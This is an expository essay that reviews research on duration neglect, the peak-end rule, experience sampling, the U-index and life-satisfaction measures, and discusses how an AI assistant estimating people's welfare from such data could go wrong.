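In *Joint Comment on "When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?"*, Ariely, Kahneman and Loewenstein (2000) set out where they agreed and disagreed about duration neglect. Ariely and Loewenstein pointed out that only 17% of the patients had received no drugs, and that the sedatives disturb people's sense of time. Kahneman replied that the patients' worst pain still averaged 7.7 out of 10, that prompting them every minute made it hard for them to lose track of time, and that the doctors, who were not sedated, also ignored duration.

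The later trial of 682 patients gives better evidence on this point. Average pain and length were unrelated in that trial, and each varied from patient to patient by about half its mean. If patients had added up their pain, average pain and length should therefore have predicted their overall ratings about equally well. Redelmeier and colleagues instead found correlations of .56 for average pain and .10 for length, so patients evidently didn't add up their pain. Among patients who had no anaesthetic, the correlation with length was .01.

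The trial was less informative about whether a better memory makes people more likely to return. It was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a ten-point difference in return rates, but the observed difference was only five points. Of the patients who ranked the colonoscopy as the worst of eight unpleasant experiences, 45% returned, compared with 64% of those who ranked it as the least bad. This comparison was not randomised, so something else about the patients could explain the difference. The longer ending seemed to help most among patients who were otherwise unlikely to return (43% returned with it, 32% without) and to make almost no difference among the rest. The researchers formed these groups using predictors they had found in the same data, so the result needs to be tested in a new trial.

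### Do peaks and ends beat a plain average?

In *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) combined 174 effect sizes in a meta-analysis. Peak-end scores correlated .58 with people's later evaluations of an experience (95% confidence interval .49 to .66). The experience's beginning, least intense moment and trend all predicted those evaluations less well, and its length had essentially no effect. But the average of all the moments predicted them about as well as the peak and end did.

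If the average feeling during an experience predicts memory as well as the peak and end do, people may be remembering roughly how bad the experience typically was and leaving out only how long it lasted. Popular accounts of the peak-end rule suggest instead that only the peak and end shape memory. In the colonoscopy trial, average pain (.56) predicted memory better than the worst moment (.44) or the final three minutes (.33). A combination of the worst moment and the ending could have reached only about .55 even if the two had been completely unrelated, and any ordinary overlap would lower that figure. Fredrickson and Kahneman also calculated the average feeling during each film clip, but set it aside because it added nothing to the prediction from the peak and end.

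Averaging could also explain the cold-water choices. If discomfort was close to 8.5 throughout the first minute, the long trial's average was about 7.8, so a student who judged by averages would have preferred it too. Averaging would fail to explain the choices only if discomfort built up so slowly that the first minute averaged less than 6.45, because the extra half-minute would then have raised the average.

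Two other results suggest that endings affect people's judgments separately from the average. In an early experiment by Varey and Kahneman, people read discomfort ratings that someone had supposedly given every five minutes. They judged the series 2-5-8-4 much less unpleasant than 2-5-8. Adding the 4 lowers the average only from 5 to 4.75, but lowers the peak-end score from 8 to 6. The colonoscopy trial is more persuasive because patients rated their memories of their own pain. Three extra minutes at 1.7 would reduce the average pain of a 27-minute examination from 3.7 to 3.5, which seems too little to explain a half-point improvement in how patients remembered it. It is reasonable to conclude that the average explains most of the predictable differences between people's memories, and that deliberately improving the ending can still change them somewhat.

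An AI could make some use of memories that track average intensity, because it can measure duration separately. Kahneman and colleagues suggest asking people two questions, how long an episode lasted and how intense it was on average. A pain that someone remembers as a 4 would then count as 40 point-minutes if it lasted ten minutes and 120 if it lasted thirty. These estimates would be rough, because a correlation of .58 leaves about two-thirds of the variation in people's evaluations unexplained.

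### Replications and more complicated experiences

No independent laboratory seems to have published a direct replication of the cold-water choice experiment, so the main support for its result is still the original researchers' repeat with 37 students. Other researchers have mostly tested whether the peak-end rule applies to new kinds of experience, with mixed results.

The peak-end rule failed clearly when extended to small treats. An earlier study had reported that children given a chocolate bar and then some bubblegum were less satisfied than children given only the chocolate. Mah and Bernstein (2019), in *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults*, ran three similar experiments with 988 people aged 2 to 97. In the largest, people who received a Mars bar rated their satisfaction at 5.72 out of 7, and those who received a Mars bar followed by a lollipop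 rated it at 5.76. A lollipop alone scored 4.53, so people did like it less. Across the three experiments, the data were nearly eight times as likely if there was no peak-end effect as if there was one. Receiving a sweet takes almost no time and people gave their ratings at once, so these experiments provide little evidence about painful episodes that people recall later. They do suggest that adding a small pleasure to a larger one need not make people less satisfied.

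Kahneman and colleagues acknowledged that their experiments used only short episodes and passive participants, and that no episode combined pleasant and unpleasant moments. Strijbosch, Mitas and colleagues (2019), in *From Experience to Memory*, tested a mixed experience by showing 40 students a virtual-reality film of about 14 minutes. In the film, two scientists joyfully bring an android to life, then one scientist kills the other and turns on the viewer. Immediately after the film, the most pleasant moment explained 42% of the variation in overall ratings, and the average explained 29%. About a week later, the average explained 46% and the peak-end score 29%.

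The study is small, and the students reconstructed their feelings scene by scene after they had already given an overall rating. It also exposes an ambiguity in the rule, because Strijbosch and colleagues counted the most pleasant moment as the peak even though the worst moment was slightly further from neutral. The most intense moment is clear for a cold hand, but a wedding with a family quarrel has two candidates, and the rule doesn't specify how to combine them.

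Some recent work favours the peak-end rule over the average. *The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks* (2026) reports experiments with a word-learning app, in which the peak-end average explained 58% of the variation in learners' later ratings and did significantly better than the mean of their page-by-page ratings. Learners gave similar ratings to longer and shorter tasks, but the study had little statistical power, so this is weak evidence that length had no effect.

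How well peaks and ends predict memory also seems to depend on how long ago the event was and how long a period people are recalling. According to the review of earlier findings in *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (2026), peaks and ends lose much of their predictive power between three and seven weeks after an event. When people evaluate a whole day, the best predictor is the average of their feelings weighted by how long each lasted, and they largely ignore how the day ended. Back (2025) found that peak and end effects in recall of longer periods also depend on how researchers word the question. The result for whole days is encouraging for using memory as a measure. Because days are all about the same length, ranking them by average feeling gives nearly the same order as ranking them by total, so duration neglect does little harm.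 Duration neglect is a problem when comparing a short episode with a long one.

### When ignoring length is a mistake

People do care how long pain lasts when they notice its length. In unpublished experiments that Kahneman and colleagues mention, participants who saw a short and a long pain profile side by side almost always chose the short one, but most reversed that ranking when they judged profiles one at a time. Kahneman and colleagues also doubt that any student in the cold-water experiment would have kept his hand in the slowly warming water if offered a dry towel after 60 seconds. An AI that described both trials to these students, including their lengths, would therefore learn something different about them than an AI that watched which trial they repeated.

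Ariely and Loewenstein think that leaving length out of memory is usually sensible. Someone who remembers that a massage was pleasant can decide separately whether to book thirty minutes or sixty. If the memory already included the length of the last massage, they would have to subtract it before considering the next one. Ariely and Loewenstein argue that duration neglect leads to bad choices only when people don't know how long the next experience will last, cannot stop it, and could have correctly expected it to last about as long as the previous one, a combination they consider rare. Kahneman thinks the problem is more common, because people normally evaluate events one at a time, with nothing to remind them of the length.

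Both sides have a point, and they are partly talking about different situations. A traveller choosing between a five-day cruise in first class and two weeks in tourist class knows how long each lasts and will weigh that. A patient deciding whether to have another procedure may have only the memory of the last one. But how long the last one took may be a poor guide for that patient. Ariely and Loewenstein asked four experts, whose answers suggested that the length of one colonoscopy does not predict the length of the same person's next.

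### Is a better memory worth some extra pain?

A defender of the long trial could reply that a less unpleasant memory is itself a benefit. Redelmeier and colleagues argue similarly that some memories are worth improving because they are unpleasant in themselves or because they influence later decisions.

This does not justify the students' choices. They already had both memories when they chose, so they did not need to repeat the long trial to get the better one. Nothing they told the researchers suggested that they were accepting more pain in exchange for a better memory. If the experimenter had run the third trial, relying on the more favourable memory would have led them to endure an extra half-minute of discomfort.

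Someone who remembers a colonoscopy as less painful than it was might be more willing to have another, which could save their life. The value of a more pleasant memory therefore depends largely on what it leads people to do. Kahneman and colleagues suspect that duration neglect also helps explain why some addicts do not regret their addiction. A person who remembers intense pleasures and milder pains, but not how long each lasted, may judge the whole period good even if most of it was unpleasant.

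Asking for consent does not fully resolve the problem. Kahneman and colleagues expect that few patients would agree in advance to extra pain whose only purpose was to leave them with a less unpleasant memory. Yet their results imply that patients who had been through both versions would generally ask for the longer one. People usually give more weight to a preference based on experience than to one based on a description, but here the preference based on experience seems to rest on a faulty evaluation. Kahneman and colleagues leave open which preference should prevail.

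Doctors can often improve a patient's memory of a procedure without adding pain. Armitage points out that they can do this by reducing the worst pain with analgesia, and reads the meta-analysis by Alaybek and colleagues as showing that peak pain affects memory more than pain at the end. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend being especially gentle in the last part of a procedure, which need not make it longer. Both approaches reduce the pain itself as well as the memory of it, so an AI advising the doctor should recommend them whether it aims at total or remembered utility. Adding painful minutes to improve the memory by half a point on a ten-point scale, with an uncertain effect on return visits, seems unjustified unless the patient has agreed to it.

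## Reports of feeling collected during daily life

People's memories of an experience largely leave out how long it lasted, so an alternative is to ask them how they feel at the time. Experience sampling does this at random moments, much as a pollster learns about a country by surveying randomly chosen voters.

### From random alerts to an average

*A Wandering Mind Is an Unhappy Mind* (Killingsworth and Gilbert, 2010) used an iPhone app to contact people at random moments during their waking hours. The app asked "How are you feeling right now?", and users answered on a slider from very bad (0) to very good (100). They also reported what they were doing and whether they were thinking about something else.

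Because the alerts come at random times, long activities count for more than short ones, and no one has to remember how long they lasted. Someone who spends an eighth of their waking time commuting will be commuting at about an eighth of the alerts, so a simple average of the ratings estimates the person's average momentary happiness. To estimate total utility, a researcher subtracts the neutral rating from this average and multiplies the result by the hours awake, which assumes that the ratings are in units that can be added up.

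Peeters, Van Den Noortgate and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Methodological Variation in Experience-Sampling Research From Design to Data Analysis*, reviewed 162 recent studies and found medians of five alerts a day, ten days and a 77% response rate, or about 38 answers per person in a typical study. That is enough to compare large groups but not to measure one person's feelings precisely. Suppose someone is in an unpleasant state for 12.5% of their waking life. Thirty-eight random answers would catch about five unpleasant moments, and by chance alone the estimate could easily fall anywhere between 2% and 23%. To get within 2.5 percentage points of the truth, an AI would need about 670 answers, or nearly six months of alerts at the same pace. Short episodes are also easy to miss, because five alerts spread over 16 hours have only about a one-in-ten chance of landing in a particular 20-minute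 episode.

Pooling ratings from several people can produce misleading averages. Suppose Ana rates her lunches at 80 and her commutes at 70, while Ben rates his lunches at 50 and his commutes at 40. Both feel ten points worse when commuting. But if Ana answers nine alerts on the train and one at lunch, and Ben does the reverse, the pooled averages are 67 for commuting and 53 for lunch, which makes commuting look better. Researchers avoid this mistake by comparing each person's ratings with that person's own average, and they treat differences between people's averages as a separate question. Ben may be less happy than Ana, or he may prefer lower numbers. The ten-point difference between his lunches and his commutes holds either way, as long as he uses the scale consistently.

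### Wandering minds and mixed feelings

Killingsworth and Gilbert analysed reports from 2,250 adults with a mean age of 34, about three-quarters of whom lived in the United States. In 46.9% of the reports, people were thinking about something other than what they were doing, and they felt 8.8 points worse at those times. They felt 23.9 points worse when their minds had wandered to something unpleasant and 7.2 points worse when it was something neutral, while pleasant thoughts made no detectable difference. Unpleasant thoughts made up only 26.5% of the wandering but account for almost three-quarters of the overall gap (0.265 × 23.9 is about 6.3 points), so the paper's title, "A Wandering Mind Is an Unhappy Mind", seems too broad.

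Killingsworth and Gilbert concluded from the order of events that mind-wandering was generally the cause of the unhappiness. That is plausible, but they did not assign anyone to daydream, and a looming deadline could cause both the mind-wandering and the bad mood. Their more important finding for an AI is that people's activities explained only 4.6% of the variation in each person's happiness from moment to moment and 3.2% of the variation between people. Mind-wandering explained 10.8% and 17.7%. An assistant with access to a user's full calendar could therefore infer very little from it about how the user felt.

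A slider of this kind, running from very bad to very good, can show that one moment is better than another but not how many moments are good, because people who feel neither good nor bad may not put themselves at 50. Questions about separate emotions give a better idea of how many moments are good. *National Time Accounting* (Krueger, Kahneman and colleagues, 2007) reports that most people's predominant feeling is positive most of the time, which makes any moment dominated by a negative feeling noteworthy.

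According to *Measuring affect dynamics*, people in experience-sampling research report mixed emotions about a third of the time. This makes it hard to avoid choosing how much displeasure counts relative to pleasure, because that weight can determine whether a moment is good or bad overall. A mother who feels pride at 5 and sadness at 4 as her son leaves home scores +1 if the two count equally, and −1 if sadness counts one and a half times as much.

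### Reconstructing the previous day

Answering alerts for days is a nuisance, so Kahneman, Krueger and three colleagues designed day reconstruction as a substitute that takes a single session. *As cold as a fish?* describes the procedure. Participants first write a diary of the previous day, divided into episodes such as eating breakfast, commuting or writing a report. They know they won't have to show it to anyone. Using the diary, they then report when each episode began and ended, what they were doing and how they felt. Writing the diary first discourages them from going straight to the most memorable events.

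The method still relies on memory, but less than an overall judgment does. The start and end times give each episode's duration, so the participant has to recall only how the episode felt, much as in Kahneman's two-question proposal for painful episodes. The individual ratings can still be wrong. For example, a two-hour dinner that ended in a quarrel gets one rating, and the quarrel may influence it too much.

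Schneider and colleagues (2020) found that day reconstruction and experience sampling give similar information about people's emotional levels and, to a lesser extent, about how much their emotions vary, but not about more complex patterns of change. Day reconstruction therefore seems an acceptable substitute for experience sampling when ranking people by their average feeling. It would be a poor way to study how a bad mood builds up and fades during an afternoon.

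The methods also seem to give different results for work. *Just how miserable is work?*, a meta-analysis, compared positive feelings during work and outside it. In studies that collected feelings in real time, people felt 0.09 standard deviations better at work, a difference that chance could explain. In day-reconstruction studies, they felt 0.33 standard deviations worse. The contrast between the methods became statistically significant only after the researchers excluded an outlying study. The two sets of studies also had different participants, so the evidence is weaker than a comparison in the same people would be.

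If the difference is real, a likely explanation is that people reconstructing a working day partly fill it in with their beliefs about work. Krueger and colleagues make a similar criticism of surveys that ask how much people generally enjoy their job or looking after their children. People answer according to how much they think they ought to enjoy the activity, and may worry about looking like a bad parent. Asking about yesterday's 9 a.m. meeting leaves less room for such beliefs, but perhaps still some. An AI that helped someone decide how many hours to work could give different advice depending on which kind of report it had learned from.

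With either method, an activity's rating doesn't automatically include its effects on the rest of the day. Krueger and colleagues give the example of exercise, which may raise someone's mood for hours. An assistant that scheduled whatever activities people rate highest while doing them could easily drop exercise and make the evening worse. The benefit of exercise appears in later ratings, but the assistant has to look for it there.

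### The share of time in an unpleasant state

Whichever method researchers use, people may use the rating scale differently. Krueger and colleagues proposed the U-index (for "unpleasant" or "undesirable") to reduce this problem. They count an episode as unpleasant if the person rates the strongest negative feeling strictly higher than the strongest positive feeling. The U-index is the share of waking time a person spends in unpleasant episodes.

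Suppose someone in a meeting rates "happy", "friendly" and "enjoying myself" at 3 out of 6 each, "frustrated" at 5, and "angry" and "depressed" at 0. Frustration is the strongest feeling, so the meeting counts as unpleasant. Comparing averages would make it pleasant, because the positive feelings average 3 and the negative ones 1.7. Krueger and colleagues prefer to use the strongest feeling because negative emotions often occur separately. A furious person may not be sad, so averaging the two ratings would make the fury look mild.

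Suppose a colleague has the same feelings but avoids the ends of the scale, so the 3s stay at 3 and the 5 becomes a 4. The meeting still counts as unpleasant. More generally, if P is the strongest positive rating and N the strongest negative one, then N > P exactly when f(N) > f(P), for any strictly increasing function f. The U-index therefore doesn't need the function v that converts ratings into amounts of happiness, or the weight w between pleasure and displeasure.

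This robustness comes at the cost of most of the information about intensity. A day with two bad hours out of 16 has a U-index of 2/16, or 12.5%, in all of these cases:

| The two bad hours | The other 14 hours | U-index |
|---|---|---|
| Mild irritation | Happy | 12.5% |
| Agony | Happy | 12.5% |
| Agony | No feeling either way | 12.5% |

The last row follows from the word "strictly". If someone rates every feeling at zero, no negative feeling is stronger than the positive ones, so the index puts that hour in the same category as a happy one. Krueger and colleagues compare the index to a poverty rate, which counts people below a line without recording how far below it they are. They think losing this information about intensity is acceptable. That may well be true for describing a population, but an AI that used the index to choose between treatments would choose one that spared someone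 two hours of irritation over one that spared them an hour of agony.

The U-index can also mislead if people use the scale differently for good and bad feelings. Someone who has learned never to admit to much anger will have a low U-index however angry they are. The choice of emotions on the questionnaire matters too, because adding another negative one can raise an episode's strongest negative rating but never lower it. Figures from two surveys are therefore comparable only if both cover the same feelings.

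Krueger and colleagues developed the index partly for comparisons between countries, where differences in scale use are probably largest. They applied it to a telephone survey of about 4,000 Americans and to a comparison of the United States and France. Other international work uses net affect, which subtracts negative ratings from positive ones and so depends on the size of the ratings. *Multi-Country Evaluation of Affective Experience* reports interviews with 47,222 adults in seven countries, using a shortened day reconstruction. Net affect was more positive in Ghana and South Africa and less positive in India. Ghanaians would rank higher without feeling any better if they favour the top of the scale. The same study found that people's feelings tended to improve during the day in most of the countries. That result is easier to trust, because a national habit of giving high ratings would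 affect morning and evening alike.

Governments can collect such data regularly. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the American Time Use Survey included a well-being module in 2010, 2012, 2013 and 2021. *COVID-19 and Subjective Well-Being in the United States* (Song, 2025) uses the 2013 and 2021 rounds to study how well-being changed during the pandemic.

### The moments when nobody answers

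In the typical study in Peeters and colleagues' review, people ignored almost a quarter of the alerts. Suppose they were in an unpleasant state at 10% of the alerts they did answer. The true figure for all alerts would be 7.7% if none of the missed moments was unpleasant, and 31% if all of them were. It is presumably much closer to 7.7%, but the missed moments are unlikely to be average, since few people answer their phone during a furious argument or sex.

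If equal numbers of the best and worst moments go unreported, the plain average might still be about right, but a hedonic balance that gives extra weight to displeasure would be distorted. Leaving out an hour at +5 and an hour at −5 doesn't change the balance if the weight on displeasure, w, is 1, but if w is 2, the missing hours total −5 and the day looks better than it was.

Researchers can let people answer late, and the studies in the review that set a fixed limit allowed a median of 30 minutes. This probably raises the response rate, but someone who ignores the question "How are you feeling right now?" during an argument and answers it 25 minutes later may report a much calmer moment. Day reconstruction does better here because that person can still list the argument as an episode the next day.

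The studies also leave some participants out of the analysis entirely. The median study began with 153 people and analysed 123. Almost half of the studies excluded people who answered too few alerts, usually fewer than about a third. If someone stops answering because they are depressed, such a rule removes the kind of person a measure of net well-being most needs to include. Fewer than 4% of the studies used a representative sample, and only 19% reported checking for careless answers. These practices seriously weaken any estimate of how much of human life is unpleasant, though they may do little harm in research on how one feeling leads to another.

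### Whether asking changes the answer

Being asked about one's mood several times a day could change it. In *A Mixed-Method Investigation Into Measurement Reactivity to the Experience Sampling Method*, Eisele, Vachon and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 151 students to receive three, six or nine questionnaires a day for two weeks. Over that period, the students' positive feelings declined, they completed the questionnaires faster, and their ratings varied less.

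The decline alone does not show that the questions made the students unhappy, because there was no comparison group without questions. Eisele and colleagues spread the starting days evenly across the groups, so the day of the week is less likely to explain differences between them. Comparing groups that received different numbers of questionnaires is a better test. If answering lowered people's mood, nine questionnaires a day should have lowered it more than three, but the effects of frequency were inconsistent. The study was not designed with enough participants to test this reliably, so a modest effect remains possible.

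An earlier experiment that Eisele and colleagues cite suggests that the effect may differ between people. Those high in neuroticism or depression became less happy when they reported their happiness more often, while others became happier. An AI assistant that asked its users how they felt throughout the day might therefore do the most harm to its most vulnerable users.

The shrinking variation in the ratings is a separate problem. The students may have been learning to use the scale, for instance by saving its extremes for extreme feelings, in which case later data would be better than earlier data. Or they may have been getting bored and giving similar answers every time. Boredom should also weaken the relationships between answers to different questions. Earlier studies looked for this and did not find it, but one study of social media use found that people's reports matched their recorded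 use less well over time. An assistant with six months of ratings could easily conclude that a user's life had become calmer when the user had only become bored with the slider.

### What a sincere report can miss

Experience sampling also assumes that people can tell how they feel. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that they are often wrong about their own current experience, even when they are paying attention. In one of his examples, his wife remarks that he seems angry about doing the dishes. He examines himself honestly and finds no anger, but he is usually mistaken, because she can read his face better than he can introspect. The philosopher Daniel Haybron compares some moods to the whine of a refrigerator, which people stop hearing until it switches off. Someone who has been tense for years may report feeling fine and recognise the tension only in the second week of a holiday.

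Despite these arguments, reports of feeling evidently vary with something real. Krueger and colleagues review a good deal of evidence that they correlate with outcomes other people can check. In a study of 513 older adults in Berlin, for instance, the balance of positive over negative feeling predicted who would die in the following three to six years. Illness could explain some of this, but experiments that put people in a good mood also change their behaviour, for example by making them more likely to help others.

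But this kind of evidence cannot reveal an error that affects every report equally. If everyone overlooked the same amount of background tension, happier people would still live longer, but every average would be too high. Overlooked feelings, as in Haybron's refrigerator example, are therefore a bigger problem for judging whether a life is good on balance than for judging which of two commutes is worse.

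Even a perfectly accurate report of feeling leaves out anything that matters to people but doesn't change how they feel. An early survey by the economist Thomas Juster told people to rate whether they liked an activity, not whether they thought it was important. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that their accounts omit people's sense of fulfilment with their lives as a whole.

An experience-sampling study cited by Krueger and colleagues found no significant difference in average mood between kidney failure patients on dialysis and a matched comparison group. This may be partly because patients, like anyone else, spend most of the day thinking about other things. Paraplegics are likewise in a fairly good mood more than half the time only a month after their accident. An AI that measured welfare only by average mood would assign little value to curing kidney failure, apart from the extra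 years of life. Hedonists can reply that healthy people overestimate how bad dialysis feels. Most patients would probably still want the cure, and on a desire theory, getting it counts towards their welfare whatever its effect on their mood.

### Measuring feelings without asking

Many of these difficulties would disappear if a device could detect how people feel. In a passage quoted on the web page *experience sampling method*, Kahneman proposed replacing self-reports with a measure of the difference in electrical activity between the left and right sides of the brain's prefrontal cortex. He regarded this measure as a well-validated indicator of the balance between positive and negative feelings, and thought a portable version was technically feasible.

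Faces and writing also give some information about people's feelings. Krueger and colleagues describe a study of women's college yearbook photographs, in which those with a genuine smile at 21 were more likely to be married by 27. In another study, researchers coded the emotional content of short autobiographies that young American nuns had written in 1930. The nuns in the most positive quarter lived ten years longer on average than those in the least positive quarter, even though they had similar diets, routines and medical care. But both studies concern lasting differences between people. To add up moments, an AI would need to know how someone felt at each one, which a cheerful essay written at 22 doesn't show.

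A phone records where its owner is and how much they move on a given day. These records mostly indicate what the person is doing, but in Killingsworth and Gilbert's data, activity explained less than 5% of the variation in a person's happiness. Someone sitting on a train may be planning a wedding or dreading a diagnosis. Messages and searches might reveal which, but collecting them would considerably invade the person's privacy.

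A more basic limit on all such measures is that a voltage or a heart rate becomes a measure of happiness only after someone has matched it with what people say about their feelings. Kahneman, too, proposed "appropriately validated" measures. A model trained on reports will tend to reproduce their errors, including any error about where neutral lies. It will also be least reliable where it would be most useful, in the arguments and emergencies during which people did not answer their phones, because it has no reports from those moments to learn from.

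For now, passive data seem more useful for deciding when to ask. Peeters and colleagues describe designs in which an event of interest triggers a period of more frequent questions. An assistant that detected a sleepless night could send two or three extra alerts the next day and catch episodes that five random alerts would probably miss. It would then have to give each of that day's answers less weight in the average. Otherwise bad days would count for more just because the assistant asked about them more often.

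## Remembered feelings and life satisfaction in surveys

Few people will answer alerts on their phones for months, so most surveys ask a single question about the past few weeks or about life as a whole. An AI assistant could do the same with almost no effort from its users. To find out how much information such answers lose, researchers have sampled people's feelings for a while and then asked the same people to look back.

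### Four weeks of happiness in one answer

Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, followed 1,889 people in Germany and Poland, about four-fifths of them women. Four or five times a day for four weeks, participants rated from 1 to 6 how far they agreed that they felt happy. Afterwards, all of them rated the statement "In general, I feel happy". Some also answered one of two questions, assigned at random: how happy they had felt over the past four weeks, or what their average answer had been during the study.

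| Question asked afterwards | Correlation with average sampled happiness | Extra weight of the happiest moment | Extra weight of the last moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy in general | .68 | .13 | .14 |
| Happy over the past four weeks | .58 | not detectable | .10 |
| Average answer during the study | .74 | not detectable | not detectable |

The extra weights apply to people with the same four-week average. Among them, those whose last report was one standard deviation higher tended to give general ratings .14 standard deviations higher. Peaks and ends therefore affect memory outside the laboratory too, but only slightly. Adding them to the average raised the explained share of the variation in general ratings from 46% to 48%. The effects were often larger for a whole week than for a moment. For example, people who estimated their average answer gave no extra weight to their happiest moment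 but some to their happiest week (.21).

These correlations show only whether memory ranks people correctly, so the remembered levels could still be wrong. Participants remembered being happier than their sampled reports indicated, by about a third of a standard deviation, but they exaggerated bad feelings more. When asked about the past four weeks, they remembered anxiety as 1.20 standard deviations above the sampled average and stress as 1.13 above it. A hedonic balance that an AI computed from remembered feelings would therefore probably be lower than one computed from sampled feelings.

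Researchers have usually attributed this gap to faulty memory, but Anvari, Moeck and colleagues reject that explanation in *The "Memory-Experience Gap" for Affect Does Not Reflect a General Memory Bias*. People may instead take a question about a month to be asking about more notable feelings than a question about this minute. The results for wording fit this idea. When Scharbert and colleagues asked for the average answer instead, the excess fell to 0.67 for anxiety and 0.46 for stress, even though these participants had to recall an equally long period.

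People seem to recall a single day fairly well. *How was your day?* (Neubauer et al., 2020) found that evening ratings agreed closely with the average of the day's reports and distinguished good days from bad ones. People still remembered negative feelings as more intense than they had reported during the day, though the gap was smaller at older ages. An assistant could use a few days of alerts to estimate how much a user's evening ratings exceed the day's reports, and then rely on the evening question. It would need a separate correction for each feeling.

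The assistant should be more careful about asking users what makes them feel better. The University of Lucerne's *Behaviour and emotions* reports a 2026 study of people with and without depression or social phobia. The study found that when people recall how their behaviour and feelings go together, their answers tend to reflect their beliefs. For example, a user who believes that running improves their mood is likely to say so even if it doesn't. Smartphone reports gave a more accurate picture.

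### Who wants to go on the same holiday again

People may act on their memory of how they felt even when that memory is imperfect. In *What to Do on Spring Break?*, Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues (2003) asked students how much they expected to enjoy their spring break, sampled their feelings during it, and later asked how they remembered it. The students also said how much they wanted to take a similar holiday. Remembered enjoyment directly predicted that wish, and once the researchers accounted for it, neither expectations nor feelings during the trip improved the prediction.

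The experience could still have influenced the wish by shaping the memory. The study was small, with 46 students according to the Association for Psychological Science and 41 according to the British Psychological Society, and it measured a stated desire rather than a booking. A single study of this size cannot establish that the experience has no separate influence.

The Association for Psychological Science also describes a study of a bicycle trip in which experience and memory differed much more. Beforehand, 5% of the cyclists expected to be disappointed. During the trip, 61% said they were, but as little as a week later, only 11% remembered being disappointed. A travel assistant that learned from reviews would confidently recommend this trip to similar people. It would correctly predict that they would be glad they went, even though most of them would be disappointed at some point during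 the trip. Wirtz and colleagues conclude that reports sampled during an experience may be better for finding out what it was like, while remembered reports may be better for predicting choice. An AI trained to predict choices will therefore tend to learn remembered utility, even if nobody intended it to.

### What people consider when they rate their lives

Neither a life-satisfaction question nor its main alternative, the Cantril ladder, asks people to remember how they felt. On the ladder, respondents rate their lives from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. *Are international happiness rankings reliable?* (2025) compares the two questions, which researchers often treat as interchangeable.

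*Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data* (Fabian, 2021) describes how much work respondents have to do to rate their life satisfaction. They have to decide what counts, such as whether to include their household and whether to consider this week or the past year. They then have to weigh, say, a good salary against a bad marriage. Finally, they have to turn the result into a number, which depends on the lives they compare theirs with. A 10 could stand for the life of a basketball star or for the best life that seems realistically open to them. Surveys leave all of this to respondents, who usually answer within seconds.

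People probably don't answer life satisfaction questions in the same way every time. Fabian cites correlations of only 0.5 to 0.7 between the same people's answers one day to two weeks apart. Suppose the correlation is 0.6 and ratings vary between people with a standard deviation of 2 points. Even if nothing in a user's life changed, two successive ratings would differ by 2 points or more roughly a quarter of the time. An assistant could therefore learn very little from one rating before its advice and one after. Averaging over 10,000 users would reduce this noise to about 0.02 points, which is why these questions suit national statistics better than individual feedback.

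Earlier questions in a survey can also change how people rate their life satisfaction. Fabian mentions a study in which people reported lower life satisfaction after questions about politics. Such effects helped persuade Kahneman and others that the ratings depend too much on context to be useful. The blog *Replication Index* argues that this conclusion is unsupported, and some of Kahneman's later data seem to count against it.

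Those data come from more than 450,000 responses to a daily Gallup survey of Americans, which Kahneman and Deaton analysed in *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being* (2010). People rated their lives on the ladder and answered yes-or-no questions about what they had felt during much of the previous day. None of the measures of feeling correlated with the ladder at more than .31. The table shows how some circumstances were related to each measure, where 1 is the difference associated with having roughly four times the household income.

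| Circumstance | Positive feelings yesterday | Life evaluation on the ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Income about four times higher | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| College degree | +0.03 | +0.48 |
| Weekend | +1.13 | +0.01 |
| Headache yesterday | −4.45 | −0.78 |
| No social contact yesterday | −7.13 | −0.75 |

People felt better at weekends but rated their lives the same, so they were evidently not just reporting their current mood. People with a degree rated their lives higher than people without one but reported almost the same positive feeling, which is hard to explain if people rate their lives by adding up how they have felt. The figures for headaches and solitude probably exaggerate the contrast between feelings and life ratings, because the questions about them covered the same day as the questions about feelings.

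The choice of measure could still reverse an AI's advice. Suppose a job would quadruple someone's income but leave them without company on a typical day. If the table's figures were causal effects that simply added together, the job would lower positive feelings by about six times what the extra income contributes, but it would slightly improve the person's ladder score (1.00 − 0.75 = +0.25). The figures are only associations, so they don't show what would happen to any particular person, but they show how differently money and company relate to the two measures.

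Countries also rank differently on life evaluation and net affect. In *Association of experienced and evaluative well-being with health in nine countries*, Finland had the highest life evaluations, while Ghana and South Africa had the best net affect.

### Income as a test of whether the measures agree

In a famous study, Kahneman and Deaton found that life evaluation rose steadily with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income went with about the same improvement. Positive feelings also rose with income, but only up to about $75,000 a year. People earning above $120,000 rated their lives 0.23 points higher on the ladder than people earning $90,000 to $120,000, but the share reporting positive feelings was only a third of a percentage point higher, a gap that chance could explain. Kahneman and Deaton concluded that high income buys life satisfaction but not happiness. If so, an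 AI that aimed to improve feelings would have no reason to help a well-paid user earn more.

Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, tested this with 1,725,994 experience-sampling reports from 33,391 employed Americans. People rated how they felt on the same kind of slider as in Killingsworth's study with Gilbert, and their satisfaction with life on a similar one. Momentary happiness rose with the logarithm of income without a plateau, with a slope of 0.109 up to $80,000 and 0.110 above it. But income correlated more strongly with life satisfaction (.17) than with momentary happiness (.09).

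The question format seems to explain much of the disagreement. Someone who answers "yes" when asked whether they felt a lot of happiness yesterday cannot report any more of it. In the studies that found a plateau, well over 80% of answers from people with higher incomes were at the maximum for positive feelings, compared with 5.5% of all answers on Killingsworth's scale.

Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the experience-sampling data together, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) compares the Gallup questions to a dementia test that healthy people pass easily. Such a test detects impairment but cannot distinguish average minds from brilliant ones. The Gallup questions likewise measured unhappiness, so any plateau should appear among unhappy people.

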